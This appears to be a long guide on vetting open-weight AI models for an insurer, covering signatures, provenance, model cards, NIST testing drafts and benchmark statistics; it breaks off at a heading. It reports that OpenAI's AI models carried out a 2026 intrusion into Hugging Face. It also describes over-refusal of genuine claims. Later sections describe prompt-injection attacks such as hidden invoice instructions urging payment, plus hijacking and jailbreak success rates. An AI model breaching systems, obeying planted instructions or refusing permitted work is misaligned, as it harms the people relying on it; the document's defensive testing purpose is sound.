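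A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not who made them. If the insurer takes the hash from the same page as the file, an impostor who controls that page can post a fake file and a hash that matches it. The insurer therefore has to get the hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website.

A digital signature also helps identify who signed the files. The developer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. It hashes all the model's files and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hashes. The insurer can then use the public key to check that the signature belongs to exactly these files and that someone with the private key made it.

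*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), written by staff from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, announced a free tool for signing and verifying models of any size and format. The tool comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. According to OpenSSF, developers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online account so that they don't have to guard a key for years. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue has adopted the standard.

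The examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show that, to verify a Sigstore signature, the user enters the identity that should have signed the model and the service that confirms that identity. Whoever ran the fake Privacy Filter repository could have signed every file in it, and the check would have succeeded for anyone who entered the impostor's identity. The insurer therefore needs a reliable way to learn which identity OpenAI uses, which the signing tool can't provide.

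Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the aim of signing as confirming that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". A signature can't confirm more than that, so it is still valid if the creators put a backdoor in the model or released a model that invents facts. The agencies say in the NCSC sheet that a hash or signature verifies data against its source and doesn't cover modifications made before publication. Hashes and signatures protect against tampering between the developer and the adopter, but the adopter still has to decide whether to trust the developer.

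### The breach of Hugging Face

An intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems in an attack that lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI later said its own AI models had carried it out, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset. The dataset exploited two weaknesses in how the company's servers processed datasets: one in a loader that ran code from outside, and one in a template in a configuration file. Both let plain data run as a program, which is also the problem with pickle files. The intruder then collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems and moved into several internal clusters.

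Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or demonstration apps, and that it had verified its own software packages as clean. The second statement is stronger because a company can compare a limited set of packages with known good versions, whereas finding no evidence of tampering does not mean that anyone checked every public model on the hub. Still, nobody has reported an altered model, and adopters have no particular reason to think that their copies are bad.

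The greater concern is what a future intruder could do. The hub's scans, account names and published hashes all depend on the same company's servers. An intruder who could change files there could replace both a model's weights and its published hash, and an adopter who compared the two would find a match. An adopter that had recorded the hash before 9 July could download the model again and check whether its hash had changed. A signature would also reveal the change, provided the developer's private key had never been on Hugging Face's servers. Hubs remain useful for distribution, but an adopter should keep at least one record of what it downloaded that the hub cannot alter.

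### How one model becomes another

A developer's hash and signature apply only to the files that it released, and people often alter open models. The simplest change is to upload the same files under a new name. People also compress models by storing the weights at lower precision, fine-tune them, or merge two models of the same design, for example by averaging their corresponding weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an old one without copying its weights.

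| Change | Hash of the weight files | Remaining signs of the original |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Same | The hash |
| Compression | Different | Design; weights close to the original's |
| Fine-tuning | Different | Design; weights that mostly moved only a little |
| Merging | Different | Design; weights similar to both parents' |
| Distillation | Different | Possibly similar answers |

Open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). This makes it easier for a single participant to introduce a backdoor and harder to determine who is responsible for any resulting damage. The paper also reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Even well-meant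 fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. An adopter's copy may therefore behave differently from the model that the original developer tested for safety.

A model's description can leave out its origin, as happened with Rakuten AI 3.0. Rakuten presented it on 17 March 2026 as Japan's largest high-performance AI model, and a Japanese government programme had helped to pay for it. The model card gives 671 billion parameters, names Rakuten as the developer and mentions "the best from the open-source community", but does not name a base model. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) reports that within hours developers had opened the configuration file and found DeepSeek in the field for the model type. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* identifies the base as DeepSeek V3.

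DeepSeek's licence allows others, including Rakuten, to adapt and sell its model as long as they keep its copyright notice. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼* reports that Rakuten left the notice out at first and added it after users complained. For an adopter, Rakuten's failure to name DeepSeek is more serious than the missing notice. An insurer that had decided against DeepSeek, perhaps because of the research on insecure code, could have picked Rakuten's model as a Japanese alternative and got much of what it wanted to avoid. It would also have missed any later warning about DeepSeek V3 that didn't mention Rakuten.

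In a similar case in September, the Saudi company HUMAIN released HUMAIN M3 and described it as "100% Saudi". Readers noticed that it had 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time, the same figures as the Chinese model MiniMax M3. Huxiu reports that the person who had announced the model then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's model.

An account called rakuten-junliu adds another link to the chain with *RakutenAI 3.0 NVFP4*, a version of Rakuten's model with weights compressed to four bits. The account's name suggests a connection to the company but doesn't prove one. A signature verifies only the weights it was made for, so DeepSeek, Rakuten and this account would each need to sign their own. An adopter with enough computing power can shorten the chain by downloading Rakuten's weights and compressing them itself.

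### Tracing a model's ancestor

Reading the configuration file takes a minute and needs no special skill. One on Hugging Face, for a compressed model, still lists the model type as "deepseek_v3", with 61 layers and 256 "experts", which are sections of the network that the model uses selectively. But the model type field describes a design and doesn't show where the weights came from. A model trained from scratch with DeepSeek's published design would have the same entry. A company that wanted to hide its base model could edit the field, as long as it also adapted the software that reads it.

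Comparing the weights gives better evidence. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little. If the corresponding weights of two models are far more alike than chance would explain, probably either one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a common ancestor. Someone can disguise this relationship by reordering a model's internal units, along with their connections, without changing its answers, so a good test has to compare features that reordering doesn't affect.

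Adopters that use a model through a vendor's product cannot see the weights and can only compare answers. Similar answers are weaker evidence of a model's origin than the weights, because models that learned from similar text give similar answers, and distillation makes them even more similar. According to World Journal, some Japanese users first grew suspicious of Rakuten AI 3.0 because it mentioned China's claim to the disputed Senkaku islands as well as Japan's. Any model with a broad knowledge of the news could have done that, so the answer was much weaker evidence than the configuration file.

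The uses of a provenance test depend on its rate of false matches. If a test wrongly linked one pair of unrelated models in a thousand, comparing a new model with two million others on Hugging Face would produce around 2,000 false matches. Comparing it with the 50 best-known base models would probably produce none. A test could therefore be good enough to check whether a model is DeepSeek V3 but useless for working out how all the models on a hub are related. Casper and colleagues list model provenance among the field's open technical problems, so an adopter should treat a match as a reason to question the developer and a failure to match as inconclusive.

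### What a bill of materials records

Adopters would have less to investigate if developers declared the origin of their models in a standard form, which an AI bill of materials is meant to provide. For Rakuten AI 3.0, it could name DeepSeek V3 as the base, with its version, hash and licence, then list the datasets Rakuten used for further training, the software needed to run the model and the known limitations. In the NCSC sheet, the agencies tell organisations to require and maintain such a list, and to prefer models that come with one.

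Two formats are in common use, CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation. The agencies refer readers to CycloneDX's version for machine learning. Both formats were first used to list the parts of a program and later gained fields for models and datasets. They can also record that one model descends from another, an entry that Rakuten's customers lacked. Software can read either format, so if somebody discovers a serious flaw in DeepSeek V3, a company with 200 AI applications can search all their lists at once and find the affected applications in minutes instead of asking every team.

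A bill of materials lists only what the developer chose to include. The adopter can compare the hashes with its files and the stated base model with the configuration file, but it cannot check the list of training data without seeing the data. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats signatures as a step towards tamper-proof records about models. A signed bill of materials can still contain false information, but signing gives the developer a reason to be careful, because it could not later change the list unnoticed or deny having made it.

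The agencies also mention reproducible builds, in which a developer publishes the components and instructions so that users can build the final model and compare its hash with the developer's. This works for many ordinary programs. To rebuild a large model, the insurer would need the unpublished training data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, and small differences in how chips carry out the calculations could still produce different weights. The method is realistic for smaller steps, such as checking that a compressed copy came from the stated original.

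### What a government body could run

Several of these checks give the same result for every adopter, so a government body could do them once for everyone. The NCSC sheet advises every organisation to keep a registry of the model versions it has verified, tested and approved. The right tests depend on the intended use, but a file's hash is the same for every organisation. CAISI could download a major model on the day of its release, confirm the hash with the developer through a separate channel and publish it with the date. If the developer did not cooperate, an independent record of what its official account offered that day would still be useful. The insurer could use the published hash to check whether its file matched the original, even if someone had since broken into the hub, and to identify a renamed copy.

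NIST already does similar work through its National Software Reference Library, which collects hashes of known software files, mainly so that investigators searching a computer can set aside the ordinary ones. A registry for models could start with a few hundred widely used releases and list the identities their developers sign with, so that organisations would know whose signature to expect. It would not cover most fine-tuned or compressed copies. Some companies would also mistake a listing for approval, so each entry would need a statement that NIST had confirmed the file's origin but not the model's quality.

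NIST could also test the scanners, since adopters can hardly judge these tools themselves. It could assemble a hidden collection of harmless and malicious model files, run the leading products on it, and publish how many attacks each one missed and how many false alarms it raised. NIST would need to add new files regularly, because attackers can buy the same scanners and adjust their files until the scanners no longer flag them.

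CAISI could also compare the weights of each important new model with those of the main base models and publish the likely ancestor. Few adopters would want to do this themselves for a model of 671 billion parameters, whose files take up hundreds of gigabytes. The list of possible ancestors would be short, so false matches would be rare enough for an analyst to check each one by hand.

Catching impostor models is better left to the hubs, which see every upload as it arrives. The fake Privacy Filter reached the top of the trending list in less than a day, so a government list updated weekly would have come too late for anyone who ran the fake.

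## Reading the developer's documentation

The developer's main document about a model is the model card. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face later adopted it as a text file with a block of machine-readable data at the top. The insurer should check where the model files came from before reading the card, because anyone can copy a card, as the attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter did.

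### What an adopter needs from a model card

The insurer wants to summarise claims, so it first looks for the model's intended use. If the developer built and tested the model for short conversations in English, the test results are a poor guide to how it will handle 40-page claim files in Spanish. The insurer also wants to know what data the developer trained the model on, including the languages it covers and the date it ends.

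A developer may report that its model resisted 95% of attacks, but an insurer considering the model can't use that figure without knowing which attacks the developer tried and how it ran the model. The developer may have tested the full-precision model behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests, while the insurer plans to run a compressed copy with no filter. A list of known failures is often more useful than another high score, because the insurer's engineers can use it to decide what to test first.

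The card should also explain what changed since the last version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix to an open-weight model works only if the organisations using the model choose to install the fix. The insurer can't make that choice sensibly unless it knows what the developer fixed and what else changed. Finally, the insurer needs a contact for reporting flaws. Without one, a problem it finds may stay unknown to everyone else running the same weights.

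### What developers usually publish

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card. The researchers found an explicit licence for 425 models (85%), safety-specific fields for 376 (75%) and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for 106 (21%).

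They also searched the cards for keywords based on NIST's categories of generative AI risk. Terms about information security appeared in 288 cards, terms about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and terms about harmful bias in 183. A keyword search matches disclaimers as well as test results, so these counts probably overstate how many developers gave useful information.

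According to Chae and colleagues, many model cards warn that a model may generate harmful content but don't describe how the developer tested it, what failures it saw or which attacks weakened the safeguards. Because this warning applies to every language model, the insurer can't do much with it.

Model cards also tend to omit how other models influenced the one being described. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or have another model grade its answers. The new model can pick up the other model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do. Comparing weights would not reveal this influence, so adopters depend on the developer to disclose it.

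A model's popularity does not indicate the quality of its card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The developer was a much better predictor. Cards from Meta and Google had many of these keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen, which made up nearly a fifth of the sample, had few.

### Tests designed for open weights

Even a detailed card can leave out tests that are especially relevant to open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026 by the research organisation RAND, argues that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. It proposes four practices that account for these risks, numbered PE1 to PE4, and calls them proportional evaluation. It also reviews how developers evaluated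 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Developers followed all four practices for only one family, and followed none of them for most families.

One missing test is to alter a model and see how it behaves afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the RAND review and other work for the finding that developers rarely test open models under malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no such tests, and the only exception they knew of was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Stephen Casper also worked on the RAND review, so the two sources are not fully independent, but anyone can check the public documents they examine.

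The developer's safety results apply only to the original weights, but the insurer may well want to fine-tune the model on old claims. Malicious fine-tuning is mainly a misuse risk, and the insurer doesn't want to remove its own model's safeguards, but fine-tuning on claims could weaken them too. Results for altered versions would give the insurer some idea of how easily this happens. Without those results, it has to repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning.

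OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is an example of fuller documentation. Before releasing the models, OpenAI fine-tuned them as an attacker might and had outsiders review its method. One reviewer, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), notes that the card lists the recommendations OpenAI followed and gives its reasons. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. METR kept its conclusions but removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper, which OpenAI considered confidential. An outside review is better evidence than a developer's word, but adopters should check whether the developer could ask for changes.

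### What licences and use policies settle

A licence sets the terms on which others may use, change and share a model. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 61% of the models had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT. Both provide the work "as is", without a warranty, so if a summary leaves out an injury and the insurer underpays the claim, the insurer will probably bear the cost. The licence helps determine who pays for a mistake, but it is not evidence of how often the model makes one, because a developer can put the same licence on a thoroughly tested model and on one it never tested.

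Use policies are also weak evidence of how well a model performs. A developer may forbid medical uses because it found that its model gives poor medical advice, or simply because its lawyers were cautious, and a model with no such ban could give worse advice. However, a company that ignored a clear ban would find it harder to blame the developer for the result.

It is often doubtful whether these policies are legally binding. A policy that restricts users generally needs their consent or at least adequate notice, whereas an open-source licence gives permission and so doesn't need their agreement. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The Apache licence also grants broad rights, leaving little room for a separate policy to restrict them. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and also has a usage policy,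 but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it.

An adopter's lawyers should still read whatever terms exist. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, come under both the MIT licence and the licences of the models they are based on. Another 75 of the 500 models had no explicit licence, so a company may not have permission to use them.

### Unpublished training data

CISA advises stricter risk management when an organisation can't see a model's training data. Seeing that data helps even with interpreting ordinary test scores. If a public test's questions and answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. The insurer can reduce this problem by writing its own questions, but without the training data it can't tell which of the developer's published scores to discount.

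Claims about data filtering are also hard for adopters to judge. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and one in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. They say precise comparison is difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed or how much computing power it used for filtering.

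Releasing all the data would help researchers more than most adopters, who couldn't search trillions of words and might not recognise a planted example if they found it. The insurer could answer most of its practical questions from a summary of the sources, languages, dates and filtering methods, though the summary would not rule out tampering.

### NIST's draft documentation standard

NIST has been working on documentation templates since 2025. That September, NIST asked reviewers of its outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025), which parts of the templates should be required. A full draft followed in July 2026 as AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It provides one template for datasets and another for models.

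The document is a "zero draft", which NIST prepares with public input and then hands to a standards organisation. NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 for a "possibly final" revision. As of December, it is not known to have published that revision. It plans to submit the final text to the American committee that takes part in the AI work of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Any resulting standard would be voluntary, and NIST would be one of many participants in writing it.

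The basic model template has eight main fields, and a developer must fill in only the one that identifies the model. A more detailed version, the default profile, requires a few more items, such as a short description and, for models released under specific terms, the licence. It recommends many others, but a developer can leave those blank and still claim to conform. The table compares the default profile with the insurer's questions and adds a response that NIST could recommend when an answer is missing.

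| Question for the developer | Status in the default profile | Response if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for? | Recommended | Assume nobody has tested the planned use |
| Which earlier models does it derive from? | Optional | Compare its configuration and weights with likely base models |
| What data did you train it on? | Recommended | Treat provenance as incomplete |
| How did you test it? | Recommended | Disregard the published scores |
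| How well does it withstand attacks? | Optional | Assume it is vulnerable until tests suggest otherwise |
| What are its known limits? | Recommended if there are any that users might miss | Test more widely |
| What has changed since release? | Optional | Repeat the tests before updating |
| Who handles reports of flaws? | Recommended if outsiders can access the model | Plan to manage flaws without the developer's help |

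The default profile requires a dataset's documentation to include a risk analysis if someone has publicly traced harm to that dataset or a similar one, but only recommends the analysis for models in the same position. Requiring it for models too would help adopters, since they run the model and rarely see the data.

The templates also leave out separate filters that a developer supplies with a model. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz leave this to future work because practices for documenting them are less mature. An adopter therefore has to ask whether the developer's safety results depended on a filter.

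NIST could make the templates more useful to adopters without rewriting them. The draft allows anyone to create a profile for a particular setting that makes optional fields mandatory. A profile for open-weight models could require the model's ancestry, the results of attacks, a list of changes and a contact. Large buyers and hosting platforms could then ask for documentation that follows this profile.

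### A rule for missing answers

NIST could make a field mandatory without requiring developers to run every test, by accepting "we did not test this" or "we do not disclose this" as an answer. Either answer is more informative than a blank and would save the insurer from searching for a result that was never published.

Adopters would have to be careful not to favour a model because its developer reported no test results. Suppose an insurer is comparing two models. One developer reports that its model followed malicious instructions in 30% of tests, and the other reports nothing. If the insurer rejects the first model for its poor result and accepts the second, developers will learn to publish less. A better rule is to assume that the undocumented model is at least as weak as the documented one until the insurer has tested both in the same way. The insurer shouldn't take the missing result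 as a sign of malice, because many developers have not run the test.

A completed form is still the developer's account. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research that found a significant gap between developers' performance claims and results in independent use. The insurer can check some of the answers with little effort by comparing the stated base model with the configuration file and repeating one published test with the same settings. If either check fails, the insurer has good reason to doubt the rest of the form.

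### The cost to small developers

A university group or a single programmer who gives a model away has little time to document it. Critics of mandatory disclosure also argue that disclosures such as privacy notices cost money to produce, often fail to inform people and can put small competitors at a disadvantage. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, who are more likely to use them. This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody reads disclosures, but it doesn't address the cost of writing the cards.

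The work of documenting a model depends mostly on whether the developer has to produce new evidence or only write down what it already knows. Even a lone programmer can record which model they started from, what data they added and their contact details in an hour or so. Extensive attack tests are expensive, but a small developer could state that it had not run any. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model could also link to the original model's card and describe only the differences, since the NIST draft allows fields to refer to other documents. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to match their documentation work to their size and capacity.

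More demanding requirements could apply only to developers of the most capable models. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models, but generally exempts models released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such risks.

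Small developers would still lose some users if adopters followed a strict rule on answers missing from the documentation. An insurer may choose a well-documented model from a large company over a better one from a university that couldn't afford the tests. The insurer could instead run the missing tests itself and send the university the results to publish, so that the next adopter wouldn't have to repeat them.

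## Testing for errors and unsafe behaviour

After checking the files and reading the model card, the insurer has to run the model on work like its own and count the failures. The most useful government guidance for this is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests that CAISI published in January 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists deployers, developers and outside evaluators among the draft's main readers. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

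*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a companion guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, came out in July 2026. It sets out the main steps in order and often refers readers to the NIST draft for more detail. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain. The network wrote the guide for outside evaluators, but an insurer that tests a model itself has to take the same steps.

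### Deciding what counts as a failure

The AI 800-2 draft advises evaluators to first document what they want to measure and how they will use the results (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The insurer might write that the model will summarise about 100,000 claim files a month, in English and Spanish, for staff who decide how much to pay. The insurer can then list what could go wrong and how much each failure would matter.

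A single accuracy score does not show these differences. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that standard accuracy measures count an answer in the wrong format and the deletion of a company's database as one failure each. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the range of severity as well as the average. The insurer should count summaries that leave out a spinal injury separately from those that get the name of a garage wrong, because the first error is far worse for it.

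The insurer should also set its limits before seeing any results, because it is tempting to accept a disappointing score afterwards. The limits in this table are examples, and another company would choose others.

| Failure | Test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invents or omits a fact that affects payment | Staff compare summaries with 300 past claim files | None in 300 |
| Gets a minor detail wrong | The same comparison | 5% |
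| Refuses to summarise a genuine claim | Claims that describe assaults, drugs or suicide | 1% |
| Follows instructions in a claimant's document | Claim files with planted instructions | Any success leads to tighter limits on what the model can do |
| Breaks a rule that the insurer has set | Tasks that are easier if the model breaks the rule | Any violation leads to a review before the model gets more access |

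In August, NIST (2026) proposed a broader method for building an assessment of many kinds of AI systems around an organisation's own aims. The draft, AI 200-2, calls the method TEVV-Athlon, after the initials of test, evaluation, verification and validation. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that a passing score can create misplaced confidence if nobody designed the test to measure what the organisation needed to know.

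### Choosing or building the tests

Public benchmarks are the cheapest tests to start with, and the adopter can compare its results with other people's. According to the draft, evaluators should document what each benchmark measures and whether that is the intended use itself or only something related. For example, a test of reading comprehension on news articles is related to summarising claims, but a model could do well on it and still confuse the two drivers in a 40-page accident file.

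According to Smith, CAISI considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, stable and easy to verify. Benchmarks work less well where the scoring is subjective or people take part in the task. The date of an accident in a summary is easy to verify, but two experienced claims handlers may disagree about whether the summary gives enough weight to a witness's account.

The insurer will therefore need its own test set, which it can build from past claims. It should pick most of these at random, so that the results apply to its ordinary work, and collect a separate set of hard cases, such as badly scanned or very long files. Mixing the random and hard cases would make the overall failure rate meaningless. If the insurer runs the model on its own machines, it can test with real files without sending customers' medical records to anyone. These files are also unlikely to have been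 in the model's training data. The International Network's guide explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation, although an adopter with an unusual use needs this advice more than help choosing between public benchmarks.

The network recommends dividing the test items into three groups that do not overlap. Evaluators use a handful of items to see how the model behaves. They use a larger tuning set to try out prompts and settings, and save the rest for the final test. As a rule of thumb, the tuning set contains 70% to 80% of the items and the final set 20% to 30%. With 1,200 past claims, the insurer could adjust its prompt on about 900 and keep 300 for the end. If it adjusted the prompt on the final 300, the test would partly measure how well the prompt had been fitted to those claims. The network calls tuning on the final test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in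 this kind of work.

It also helps to know how well people do the same job. The insurer can mix summaries by its own staff with the model's and have someone grade them all without knowing which are the model's. If staff miss an important fact in 2% of files, a model that does so in 1% may be an improvement.

### Fixing the settings and running the test

A test result applies to one setup. The insurer should record the hash of the weight files, the level of compression, the version of the hosting software, any filters, and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that the model receives before each task. It should also record sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance influences the choice of each word. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how the server groups requests.

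The International Network suggests starting with small runs to find mistakes in the test itself. An insurer, for example, might discover after testing 20 claims that its software cuts off every file after page 30. After fixing this, it should run the full test and keep all inputs and outputs, since a summary score cannot show why the model failed.

Running each claim through the model several times shows whether its failures are predictable. The Princeton University researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They explain that two models can each succeed 70% of the time while one fails on the same tasks in every run and the other on different tasks each time. Staff can handle the handwritten files if the insurer's model always fails on those, but they won't know which summaries to check if it fails on a different tenth of the files in each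 run. The researchers also found that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make a model fail, so the insurer should test a few versions of its prompt.

### Grading the answers

Grading often costs more than running the model. If a claims handler needs 20 minutes to compare a summary with the file, 300 summaries take 100 hours. Many evaluators instead have another language model grade the outputs using written criteria. The International Network advises checking the AI judge's grades against human grades on a representative sample.

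An AI judge can miss a large share of failures. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a language model to judge whether small chat models' replies contained harmful content, then labelled a sample by hand. The judge and the human labels agreed on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model tested. For one model, the judge classed 21% of replies as harmful, compared with 38% in the human labels. Many of the disagreements were over replies that the software had cut off at a length limit just as the model began to comply. Only one person did the labelling, so the human figures are also open to dispute, but a judge that misses almost half of the failures would make a bad model look acceptable.

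Answer keys can be wrong too. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. These errors made some models look overconfident when they had answered correctly. The insurer should have a second person check any case where the model and the answer key disagree.

### What 300 correct summaries can show

Suppose the insurer draws 300 claims at random and the model summarises all of them without a serious error. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 1%. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. More generally, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

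At 100,000 claims a month, a 1% failure rate means about 1,000 bad summaries. The true number may be far lower, even close to zero, but the test cannot rule out 1,000. A model that fails on 0.5% of claims, or 500 a month, would still process 300 claims without a failure about 22% of the time.

| Claims tested without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures per 100,000 claims | Checking time at 20 minutes each |
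|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 10,000 hours |

The testing in the last row would take one person more than five years. Few adopters have the resources to show by testing alone that a severe failure is as rare as they would like. If the insurer finds failures, the bound rises to about 1.6% for one failure in 300 and about 2.6% for three.

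The 3/n rule also holds only if the grader notices every failure and the trials are independent. If an AI judge catches only half of the serious omissions, finding none in 300 claims gives an upper bound of about 2% on their rate. Running 30 claims ten times each also produces 300 summaries, but if all 30 are simple car accidents, the insurer learns very little about house fires.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026) formalises this last problem. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The insurer will never see its 300 test claims again, so it wants to know the generalized accuracy. Its estimate of that figure is more uncertain because it depends on which claims happened to be in the test. Repeating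 the same claims improves the estimate of benchmark accuracy, but beyond a certain point only new claims make the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise.

The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can affect which model an adopter chooses. In NIST's analysis of 22 leading models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If one model gets 93% of the insurer's 300 claims right and another gets 91%, their order could easily change with a different set of 300 claims, so the insurer may do better to choose the cheaper model.

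NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. Their results on a given question were fairly consistent between runs in the set about simple tables, but varied more in the set that asks whether arguments are logically valid. An adopter without a statistician can skip this method, since NIST says that a simple average with its usual standard error gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy. The method's main advantages are narrower intervals and a clearer view of where the failures are.

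No formula can correct for a test set that doesn't resemble the real work. If the insurer tested the model on claims from a quiet year, the 1% bound no longer applies when a hurricane brings in thousands of flood claims.

### Agent hijacking

Someone who wants money from the insurer can put instructions in a document that the model will read. For example, they might add a line in tiny white type to a repair invoice, telling the model to describe the damage as fully documented and recommend payment. If the model only writes summaries, it may mislead a claims handler. If it is an agent that can approve payments or send email, the attacker may not need to fool a human.

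The standard test for hijacking gives an agent an ordinary task and hides an attack in the material it has to read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments with AgentDojo, a free set of such tests from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings, including an office and a bank. A user might ask the agent to summarise emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent follows that instruction, so the tester has to check what the agent did as well as what it told the user.

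CAISI tested an agent that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they had not been designed for them. An insurer that ran only the published attacks might have concluded that nine out of ten attacks would fail.

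Attackers can also make repeated attempts. When CAISI allowed 25 attempts instead of one, the average success rate on five selected malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80%. A fraudster who can submit many claims can likewise keep trying. The 3/n rule doesn't account for such attacks because it assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, while attackers look for inputs that nobody has tested.

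These experiments are almost two years old, but newer models can still be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, though some models resisted far better than others, and the more capable ones were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially likely to work on less resistant ones. An organisation considering a less resistant open model can therefore test it more rigorously by using attacks that have worked on more resistant models.

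The insurer should replace the simulated tasks with its own and report the results for each malicious task separately. An attack that gets the agent to send a harmless email matters much less than one that gets it to send out customers' medical records, even if the first succeeds more often.

### Jailbreaks and unnecessary refusals

A jailbreak comes from the user instead of a document. If only trained staff use the claims model, few of them have a reason to try one. But customers using a public chatbot may try to make it insult someone, give dangerous medical advice or promise a payment, and then post the result online.

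Testers can start with public collections of jailbreak prompts. Kaya tried 400 prompts from one collection, WildJailbreak, on Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. The model did what the prompt asked in 45% of cases. Published prompts set only a minimum standard, for the same reason that published hijacking attacks do, so the insurer should also have a few people spend some days trying to break its own chatbot.

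CAISI notes in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that someone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards even if it resists jailbreak prompts. The insurer's customers can only type messages, though, so tests with prompts are still informative.

A model that refuses too many requests is also faulty. Claim files describe stabbings, overdoses and house fires, and a model trained to avoid such topics may refuse to summarise them. The XSTest collection contains 250 safe requests that a badly tuned model might refuse. The insurer should run these together with the jailbreaks. Otherwise, it could choose a model that resists every attack by refusing almost everything.

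### Following restrictions

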